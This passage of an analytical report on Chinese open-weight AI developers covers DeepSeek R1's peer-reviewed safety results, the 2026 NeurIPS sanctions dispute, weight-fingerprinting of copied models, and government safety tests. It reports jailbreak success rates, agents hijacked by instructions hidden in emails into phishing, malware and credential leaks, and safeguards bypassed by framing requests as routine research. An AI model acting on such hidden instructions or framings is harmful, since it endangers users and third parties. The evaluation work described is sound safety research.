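| DeepSeek-V3, without the filter | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

When someone tried to trick the models into giving unsafe answers, R1 with its filter gave fewer than any other model compared except the filtered V3, mainly because the system rejected 87.3% of the requests. Without the filter, about six in seven of R1's answers were unsafe. DeepSeek reported this openly and advised businesses that run R1 to build a similar filter. A careful business might follow that advice, but someone who downloaded the weights to misuse them would run R1 without a filter.

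Running without a filter, the reason DeepSeek suggested, only partly explains why open models do worse under attack. Qwen2.5 and V3 are open too, and without DeepSeek's filter they gave unsafe answers to fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks, so something about R1 itself made it much easier to trick. The closed models may also look safer than they are, because their figures include the effect of any filters those companies run.

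Peer review also let through at least one misleading summary. DeepSeek wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, R1 did do well, giving unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions. Without it, the rate was 28.9%, the worst of any model in the comparison. A company planning to download R1 could easily have assumed that the praise applied to the downloadable version, which doesn't include the filter.

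All these tests measured how often R1 gave an unsafe answer, but not whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, or how easily a user could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. A developer would need to know both before deciding whether to withhold a model. The review therefore led DeepSeek to document its model's safety, as research-conduct norms require, but did not address whether to withhold the model.

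#### How people received the paper

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that it set a welcome precedent, because risks are very hard to evaluate unless developers share most of their process. Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, was pleased that others could now check and improve DeepSeek's methods. He also warned in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models.

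Others thought the review had been too lenient. A researcher in AI governance explained in Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* why he or she had written a critical commentary for another journal, *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The complaints were that the training data was missing, that other scientists would struggle to reproduce the work, and that the safety evaluation was limited. (Outside groups have since run their own safety tests on DeepSeek's models, which a later section covers.)

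The publication was popular in China, where the news trended on social media. Approval from abroad raised DeepSeek's standing at home, as foreign praise for V2 had. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models, and contrasted this with the usual reticence of Chinese firms. Fang Liang suggested in the tech360.tv report that other Chinese companies might now disclose more about safety if they wanted to publish in the world's leading journals.

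Peer review reaches only developers who choose to submit, as DeepSeek did, and a developer with more to hide could have stayed away. The process is also so slow that even a willing company can put only a few models through it. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, well before the paper about the original came out. Chinese regulation probably had more to do with DeepSeek's filter than the referees did, since compliance with local laws and policies is among the filter's eleven rules. The referees do seem to have obtained a public account of how well the safeguards worked, which is valuable because outsiders can't see the filter by examining the weights.

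### Five days in March 2026

A venue can also lose its influence over Chinese authors, as NeurIPS nearly did in the spring of 2026 in a dispute that arose from American sanctions law. The US Treasury keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), with whom Americans generally may not do business. Other government lists impose narrower restrictions on many more organisations.

On Monday 23 March, NeurIPS published the handbook for its 2026 conference. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that it contained a new clause. In it, the foundation behind the conference said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. Earlier rules had excluded only organisations on the SDN list, but the foundation now linked to a government search tool that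 also covered narrower lists. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the database listed dozens of Chinese entities, including large telecom firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC as affected.

On Wednesday 25 March, the CCF opposed the clause and called on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit no papers unless the conference changed the rule. Two researchers at Tencent turned down senior roles in the review process. Jiang Nan, a regular reviewer at the University of Illinois, also refused to review, for the first time since 2020.

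Researchers outside China were angry too. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes researchers on social media calling the rule unfair. Some proposed a boycott, and others suggested that the foundation leave American jurisdiction. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, said that the policy as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

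On Friday 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, went further than the CCF. It stopped accepting applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026, redirected the money to Chinese conferences or to international ones that respected the rights of Chinese scholars, and decided not to count NeurIPS 2026 papers in its evaluations (CAST, *Statement*, 2026). Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reports that CAST linked the dispute to China's determination to become self-reliant in science and technology.

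Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS gave way soon afterwards, on the same day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool covering many more restrictions than the law required it to apply. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations.

NeurIPS still refuses papers from SDNs, and from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one, under its *Institutional Eligibility* policy. It considers papers from organisations that appear only on the other lists. (The corrected policy page wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department instead of the Treasury.) Even this narrower rule may be stricter than necessary. According to a timeline published by Caixin Global, in 2004 the sanctions office treated ordinary peer review and copy-editing as permissible,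 and objected only to substantial rewriting or co-authorship with a sanctioned party.

### China's leverage over the conference

In this dispute, Chinese institutions objected to a Western conference's rule and threatened to withhold papers, reviewers and money. The conference removed the rule within four days. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a commentary written the next day, treats this as a case of Chinese leverage.

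Chinese institutions' share of conference papers makes that believable. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) examined the International Conference on Learning Representations, another leading AI conference, which met that April. Chinese institutions supplied about 40% of author affiliations on papers presented as posters and about 30% on those chosen for talks, which are only 4% of papers. American institutions supplied roughly 30% and 40%. The conference had selected these papers before the dispute, so the shares show what a large AI conference stood to lose. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) found that China and the United States each accounted for a substantial share of authorships at NeurIPS itself in December 2025, and they named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs of advanced AI research.

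The boycott's role in the reversal is much harder to judge. Researchers outside China were also protesting, and CAST acted only shortly before the apology, which the organisers may already have been drafting. The organisers also gave up very little, because American law had never required the wider ban. If the law had required it, NeurIPS might have lost a large part of its programme to a Chinese boycott without changing the rule. But organisations often call an unpopular decision a mistake once they have to abandon it, so the apology doesn't prove that pressure was irrelevant.

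The dispute reveals little about whether Chinese developers accept Western norms. NeurIPS was excluding people because of their employer, not because they had copied a model, invented results or skipped a safety test. Many Chinese and Western researchers objected for much the same reason, and CAST appealed to openness, cooperation and academic ethics. These reports don't name any of the five open-weight developers introduced earlier among the affected companies.

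The episode does matter for enforcement, because it showed that Chinese institutions control part of what a paper at a foreign conference is worth to Chinese researchers. In the calculation above, publication was worth 40, and a developer was willing to write a safety appendix for a one-in-four chance of it. If Chinese institutions stopped paying for travel and stopped counting the paper, and its value fell to 4, the same chance would be worth 1, which is less than the 2 assigned to the work of writing the appendix. A conference could therefore get Chinese authors to run danger tests only while Chinese institutions kept rewarding the papers. Those institutions would probably tolerate a rule that came from researchers and applied to everyone, but a rule that looked like an extension of American policy would risk the reaction of March 2026.

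Pressure to publish affects companies less than universities. A professor needs papers that the university will count, whereas DeepSeek can hire, sell and win admiration with a good model and a technical report. This weakens the CCF's influence over the company as much as the conference's.

### Whether Chinese researchers stayed away

The CCF had made its boycott conditional on the rule, so the apology removed its stated reason. CAST attached no such condition when it announced that it would not fund travel or recognise papers. Neither appears to have announced that it was withdrawing its measures, and in April The Wire China reported that the fallout was continuing despite the reversal. CAST's measures may have lapsed quietly, or they may still apply to this year's conference.

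A few signs suggest that relations did not break down completely. Months after the dispute, the organising committee listed by NeurIPS still included people from Peking University and from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. myhuiban, a third-party conference calendar, still showed NeurIPS as class A on the CCF list in a copy made after the dispute, though this is weak evidence because such a calendar can be out of date. There is no sign that the CCF demoted NeurIPS, which would have been the most damaging step open to it.

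Neither sign shows how many Chinese researchers submitted papers. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, and no count of its papers by country is available yet. A steady Chinese share would be ambiguous, because the apology came more than five weeks before the May deadline and researchers had time to return once the rule was gone. A lower share could reflect the lost funding, lingering anger, or the growing appeal of Chinese venues.

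### IJCAI and the CCF list

A change to the CCF list might be a better test of whether foreign prestige can survive without official support at home. The CCF moved the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) from class A to class B, but IJCAI 2026 still received more than 4,000 submissions from China, over 60% of the total. This suggests that Chinese researchers still valued the conference after their own professional body downgraded it.

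That conclusion depends on the order of events, which is unclear. If the CCF announced the downgrade after the submission deadline, the authors had sent their papers to what was still a class A conference. The 4,000 submissions would then show how attractive class A status was, which is almost the opposite conclusion.

Even if the downgrade came first, total submissions alone couldn't show whether researchers were drawn by prestige or by habit and convenience. A class B paper still earns some credit in a Chinese evaluation, some universities may keep using the older list for now, and researchers with a finished paper need somewhere to submit it. The number of AI researchers in China is also growing, so submissions could rise even as the average researcher became less interested.

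A fair test would compare Chinese submissions to IJCAI before and after authors knew about the change, using a similar conference that kept its class as a control. If IJCAI kept its share of Chinese submissions, foreign reputation would have some influence in China independent of the CCF list. If its share dropped sharply, much of the apparent respect for Western venues would be respect for the list.

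## Model hubs and social media: how copying and licence breaches are exposed

On a model hub, developers release files under their own names, and anyone can open those files within minutes and publish what they find. Conference reviewers, by contrast, judge an anonymous paper, often months after the model is out. Several of the best-known copying disputes in open-weight AI began in a comment thread or a post on a code-sharing site, then spread through social media and the press.

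### What Hugging Face can do to a developer

A hub has more direct power than a critic because it can require a model card, the document published with a model that states its uses, tests and limits. It can also make people request access before they download a model, attach a warning to it, or delete it. In practice, Hugging Face leaves much to the uploader. Its pages have a field for naming a model's parent, the model it was built from, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models on the site documented no parent.

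Hugging Face can suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the site's rules from August 2026. The policy's bans include sexual content involving minors, exposure of private information and infringement of intellectual property. Someone who thinks a model infringes their rights can email a takedown notice. If the uploader contests it, the complainant has 14 US business days to start legal action before Hugging Face may restore the files, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. Users can also flag content. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company said it would consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

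These rules give developers a procedure to follow when someone copies their work, but they contain nothing comparable for a model whose developer skipped the danger tests. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* records the closest thing, a general power to act against new risks that the policy doesn't list.

There seems to be no documented case of Hugging Face removing a major Chinese developer's model for breaking either kind of norm. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes the nearest case. Hugging Face took down several models that could make the Chinese president appear to sing, and a co-founder cited the rule against impersonating people without their consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Because the dispute was about impersonation and the company acted inconsistently, it is weak evidence of how the company would treat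 DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Removing a model would be a weak punishment anyway, because copies can remain available. When Civitai, a site for image models, announced a ban on models of real people, its users organised to save them, and 404 Media traced the copies to Hugging Face (*Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*). Copies can also survive without an organised effort. The original copy of MPT-7B, an American model, is no longer on Hugging Face, but another user's copy was still there when Ritch (2026) needed the model for the experiments in *Spanner*.

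Chinese developers also have their own hubs. China blocks Hugging Face, so a developer that wants users at home has to publish elsewhere too. The model card for *Yi-1.5-34B-Chat*, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, links to the same weights on Hugging Face, Alibaba's ModelScope and wisemodel. Huawei put the weights of the Pangu model discussed below on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site. A ban from Hugging Face would still hurt a Chinese developer, because foreign users find models there. It would also hurt Hugging Face, since Chinese models bring it many downloads and, as Stan observes, its whole business is hosting open models.

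Hubs therefore matter less for what their owners forbid than for what they let everyone else inspect.

### Yi-34B and the names of two layers

A model's layout is the easiest thing to inspect. An open-weight model comes with a configuration file that gives the number and size of its layers, and each block of weights, or tensor, has a name. Anyone can compare these details with another model's in a few minutes, without running either.

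In November 2023 Eric Hartford, an engineer who posts on Hugging Face as ehartford, posted a message to the developers of Yi-34B, a new model from 01.AI. The start-up, founded that year by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, was already worth $1 billion. Hartford thanked the team for an excellent model and noted that it had exactly the structure of Meta's Llama, except that two tensors in each layer had different names. They were named "ln1" and "ln2" in Yi, and "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" in Llama. He asked 01.AI to adopt Llama's names so that existing software would work with Yi.

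Other people read this as an accusation. One commenter called Yi a copy with some tensors renamed. Another argued that 01.AI was evading Meta's licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Someone who had worked on Hugging Face's code for running Llama replied that this code did not fall under Meta's licence. A participant said the Chinese media had widely criticised the Yi team that week, and TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) reported the story in English.

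Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, replied in the thread that the team had renamed tensors during experiments and forgotten to change the names back. He apologised and promised to use Llama's names. The fix was so simple that a user, chargoddard, published a converted copy, *Yi-34B-Llama*. A later description of *Yi 34B* thanks the Llama community and says the models share Llama's architecture but do not derive from it.

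That claim is probably true. Three months later the *New York Times* reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training Llama's system with new data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, answered that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face thread. Nearly all language models use the same basic design, and Meta had not invented the features that distinguish Llama's version. One of them came from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology. Models differ mainly because of their training data, and 01.AI had assembled its own. Hartford agreed that people in his field borrow each other's architectures all the time, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*.

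A matching layout is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove copying. The test can also miss copying, because a copier can rename every tensor in an afternoon.

EleutherAI thought that machine-learning researchers paid little attention to the most exaggerated claims. If so, 01.AI lost more standing with newspaper readers than with the people best able to judge the evidence, which would show that a developer can be widely criticised for the wrong thing.

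### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

A more telling test is to check whether the suspected copy's answers share the original model's peculiarities. At the end of May 2024, a team of three, including the Stanford undergraduates Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, developed by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the start-up ModelBest.

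Yicai Global reported in *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* that Llama3-V and MiniCPM had the same structure and configuration file. According to BestHub, a site for programmers, MiniCPM's weights also ran under Llama3-V's code once the variable names were changed to match. Llama3-V could even read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled the characters one by one to train its model. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, told Sun (2024) that his team had never published the data.

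Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared skill. Two teams working independently could both learn to read an ancient script from public sources, but they would be unlikely to make the same errors on the same characters.

This kind of evidence can still mislead, because a developer could reproduce another model's errors by distilling its outputs, without touching its weights. Ritch notes that tests based on outputs cannot distinguish distillation from copied weights. Distillation would also have needed explaining, but it is a different offence, and a later section covers American companies' accusations of it. Answers to ordinary questions are weaker evidence than answers to obscure ones. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical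 answers to open-ended prompts. They also warn that the test result depends heavily on which prompts the tester uses. In the Llama3-V case, the matching files made the innocent explanations hard to believe.

The Stanford students apologised within a week of the launch, and their model disappeared from public view. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Laboratory, condemned what they had done and praised the Tsinghua group's open-source work. Liu, whose team's work they had copied, was gentler, pointing out that two of the three were undergraduates with a long way to go. He told a reporter that it would be a great virtue if they admitted their mistakes and made amends (TechNode, *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model*, 2024).

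### Pangu and the arithmetic of resemblance

Comparing the weights themselves avoids both problems, at least in principle. It is also where the accusations become hardest for outsiders to judge.

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, which it presented as the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In the group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) examined four matrices in each layer that control attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the model's output. They calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which gave them four curves per model showing how the spread of the numbers changed from the first layer to the last. They then put the curves on a common scale and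 correlated them with the same curves from other models.

The four correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. For most pairs in HonestAGI's sample of twelve models, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common ancestor had nearly identical curves. One of these was a model Alibaba had made by expanding a smaller one, the method HonestAGI thought Huawei had used.

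This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, a thin basis for judging what is unusual. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so two models from one developer can score almost as high as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B did, or no higher than unrelated models. Each curve has only one point per layer, typically a few dozen in total, and leaves out nearly all the other information in billions of weights. The paper gives no probability that two independent models would match this well. It is also careless in places, giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens on one page and 15 trillion on another. It includes speculation that Huawei's engineers knew they were doing wrong, which correlations cannot show.

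HonestAGI's supporters also had as evidence a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", which zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese news site TMTPost. But copying code is not the same as copying weights, and open-source licences commonly require anyone who reuses code to keep such notices, so the line could just as well show that Huawei had followed the rules.

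Huawei denied the accusation the next day. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), it said it had not trained Pangu from another company's model and had used other people's open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The anonymous accuser, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, then became hard to question. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

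#### Better tests

Other researchers have developed tests that would provide firmer evidence in such a dispute. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, which relies on the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them consistently doesn't change the model's answers. If two models began training from different random numbers, unit 7 in one should resemble unit 7 in the other no more than it resembles the other's unit 300. Fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves the units roughly where they were.

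The test therefore shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the unshuffled version matches the other model better than the shuffled versions do. If it matches better than all of 999 shuffled versions, the probability of such a match by luck is about one in a thousand. Among 21 models, which make 210 pairs, Zhu and colleagues correctly identified all 69 related pairs. A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the units before release. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that still works after such shuffling, but it does not give an exact probability.

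Zhang and Goldstein's method produces far more extreme numbers. It compares the two models' embeddings, the tables that hold a row of *n* numbers for each word or piece of a word. The method finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other, then measures how close that rotation comes to a simple reordering of the columns. Call this score *c*. It equals *n* for a perfect match. The probability *p* of getting such a score from unrelated models then satisfies, approximately,

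ln *p* ≤ ln(*n*!) − *c*²/2.

The term ln(*n*!) is a penalty for searching all *n*! possible orderings of the columns. For a small model with 896 columns, it is about 5,199, so *c* must exceed roughly 102 for the match to be meaningful.

Zhang and Goldstein tried to defeat their own method with a model of this size, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They discarded its embeddings, gave it a different vocabulary, and trained it further. After 1.6 billion tokens, the score was 94.5 and the test detected no relationship, although every other weight had come from Qwen. After 3.3 billion tokens, the score was 179.6 and the probability of a coincidence was about 1 in 10 to the power of 4,750. The test can therefore miss a relationship soon after such a change, but a strongly positive result makes coincidence extremely unlikely.

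Ruling out chance shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether a licence allowed the reuse. Two models that started from the same random numbers would also count as related. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu, which they listed only as "of unclear origin", and they say their method is not meant for making direct accusations.

Less careful measures can produce false alarms. *FNF* (2026), one of several recent attempts to fix this, reports that a popular similarity score gave 0.86 out of 1 to a Qwen model and a GLM model that are clearly unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error such a tool can make. Their tool gives no verdict on doubtful cases, and its strongest finding is that a model's weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from another's.

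It also needs to read only a few hundred megabytes of a typical model, which takes about two minutes on a laptop. Ritch estimates that comparing a thousand medium-sized models with one another would cost about $30 in computing. Ritch has already found several models on Hugging Face whose stated parents may be wrong. The chance that someone notices a copied model, *n* in the first section's inequality, is probably much higher now than when HonestAGI posted its paper.

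### Composer and Kimi

These weight tests don't work on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Cursor, an American programming-assistant company, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain.

Moonshot's staff also investigated, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. They found that Composer split text into pieces exactly as Kimi does, and publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the licence. Such a match is only a clue, because an independent developer can borrow another model's word-splitting software. But eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed that Composer 2 had started from Kimi. He said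 the original model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2.

It is less clear that Cursor broke the licence. Moonshot lets anyone use Kimi K2.5, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue has to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. BestHub inferred from Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation that it was over the limit. It may well have been, but a valuation doesn't show monthly revenue. Moonshot's official account then changed its tone. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it congratulated Cursor, said it was proud to have provided the foundation, and explained that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Such a partnership may have had its own terms in place of the public licence.

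The remaining problem was a missing credit, which Cursor added. The two companies stayed connected after the dispute. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

### Whether the norm is Western

Chinese developers were owed credit in two of these four disputes, and Americans apologised or explained themselves. Both companies in the Pangu affair were Chinese. Even in the case of Yi, some of the harshest criticism seems to have come from the Chinese press. Developers in Korea and Japan have faced similar accusations, which a later section covers.

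It would be odd to describe this as Western norms reaching China, even though many of the legal forms are American in origin. The MIT licence, which Moonshot adapted for Kimi, dates from the 1980s and, as the think tank CEPA notes, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Moonshot itself added the demand for a visible credit, and its staff were quick to invoke it. A company that gives its models away gets much of its return in recognition, so it has a strong reason to insist on being named. Liang Wenfeng's remarks about earning respect through open source are consistent with this motive.

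Chinese developers would therefore have reason to support the norm of crediting others' work even if no Westerner cared about it, so when they give proper credit, it is poor evidence that they defer to foreign opinion.

National feeling still affects how widely an accusation spreads. Chinese state media used the Stanford students' plagiarism to disparage American research culture, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024). A few months earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that China's AI companies depended on American technology, with Yi as an example. Each story spread well in the country it flattered, though only the Chinese coverage was right about the copying.

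### Why exposure works for credit

Public exposure got quick results in three of the four cases: Llama3-V was taken down, Yi's names were changed, and Cursor named its source. These outcomes depended on easily overlooked conditions.

Outsiders could check each claim because the evidence was in public files or in answers that anyone could elicit. Usually someone could also speak for the injured side, such as the Tsinghua team or Moonshot, who knew the original well enough to recognise it and could accept an apology. Yi was an exception, since the complaint came from a user who wanted convenience, and Meta took no visible part. The remedies were minor. 01.AI had to change two names, Cursor had to add a sentence, and the students lost a project and suffered some embarrassment.

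Huawei was in a different position because, if the accusation was true, admitting it would have meant giving up a showcase for the Ascend chips and conceding that the technical report was false. Huawei denied everything, and the matter stopped there. An innocent company would have done the same, so the denial doesn't show whether any copying took place. But the case does suggest that exposure works best when a developer loses little by confessing. Four famous cases can't establish this, particularly since nobody counts the copied models that never cause a scandal. There may be a great many of them, since so many models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

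Releasing a model without testing it for dangers meets none of these conditions. Outsiders can't tell from the weights that the tests were skipped, and nobody can undo the release. The people at risk are strangers who may never be harmed, or may never learn which model was involved, so no one is in a position to demand an apology.

A hub such as Hugging Face could change the first of these conditions by requiring every developer of a large model to state on the model card which dangerous capabilities it had tested for and what it found. An empty entry would then be as visible as a missing credit, and a false entry would be a fabricated result, which researchers everywhere already condemn. Hugging Face could arguably do this under its clause on new risks. But a developer that disliked the rule could publish only on ModelScope and let users re-upload the weights to Hugging Face. Hugging Face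 would also have to enforce the rule against the companies that bring it the largest share of its traffic.

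## Outside safety tests and how developers answered them

Outsiders can download an open model's weights and test its safety, whether or not the developer did. Government agencies and research groups have done this with several Chinese models. Critics can cite a bad result as concrete evidence against the developer, as they can cite matching weights in a dispute about copying. The developer can ignore the result, dispute it, publish more about its own testing, or change the next model.

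### DeepSeek and the American testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST summarises the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

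CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

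R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. V3.1, a later and more capable model, was less secure, so DeepSeek's safeguards did not improve with each release.

The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as a victory over "adversary AI". A later section considers how such language affects how Chinese developers receive criticism. The jailbreak figure is still credible, because DeepSeek had published a similar one for unfiltered R1 in *Nature* two weeks earlier. The two tests used different questions and attacks, but R1's safety training was easy to bypass in both.

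DeepSeek appears to have published no rebuttal, and it did not visibly change what it told the public about its next major model, V4 Pro, released as a preview in April 2026. The documents for V4 mentioned no tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers, according to a review discussed below. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that V4 Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle under deliberate attack.

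### How far behind, and on whose tests

CAISI also tested V4 Pro, but only for capability and cost. Its results still bear on honest reporting, which is a research-conduct norm. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) estimated the lag at about eight months.

The difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. In PortBench, the model rewrites a program in another programming language. The test is private, so developers can't tune a model to it. V4 scored 44% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

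To combine such results, CAISI treats models as students sitting an exam. It assumes that model *i*, with ability *θᵢ*, solves task *j*, with difficulty *δⱼ*, with probability

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

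CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, so DeepSeek did not invent its scores. But DeepSeek reported tests on which V4 did well, while CAISI fixed its own list of tests in advance to avoid choosing them by their results. Z.ai also made generous claims for its GLM-5.2 model, placing it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test, but agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

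The lag is shorter for hacking alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

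### Requests that do not look malicious

CAISI's next full report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also covered safeguards. It came out a month after Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June 2026.

CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and used the most effective one for each situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

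The results on misuse were less consistent. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of the ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

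The nonprofit SaferAI found even less resistance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (which can serve both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's safeguards may respond mainly to malicious wording, which would explain both sets of findings. An attacker who describes the work as routine research would then meet little resistance.

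A high refusal rate also has drawbacks, because people who defend networks need to build and study attacks. GLM 5.2 was useful to Hugging Face in July because it would read live exploit code. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who says academics studying offensive capabilities struggle to get special access to closed models. A model that refuses nothing helps both these researchers and criminals, so a refusal rate alone cannot show whether a release does more harm than good.

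CAISI's comparison with American models exaggerates the difference between the models themselves. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filter that Z.ai may use on its service, but tested the American models with their usual filters on. The comparison is still a fair picture of what a criminal could get from each company.

In September, Anthropic tested the successor, GLM-5.3. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic found weak safeguards and compared the model's hacking ability with its own Mythos system's. Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's much cheaper ones, so it benefits if customers distrust GLM. But its complaint about safeguards is close to what CAISI and SaferAI had found in the previous version.

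### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

Most of these tests came after the developer had released the weights. Kimi K3 was an exception. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together in the meantime and published their preliminary results on 23 July.

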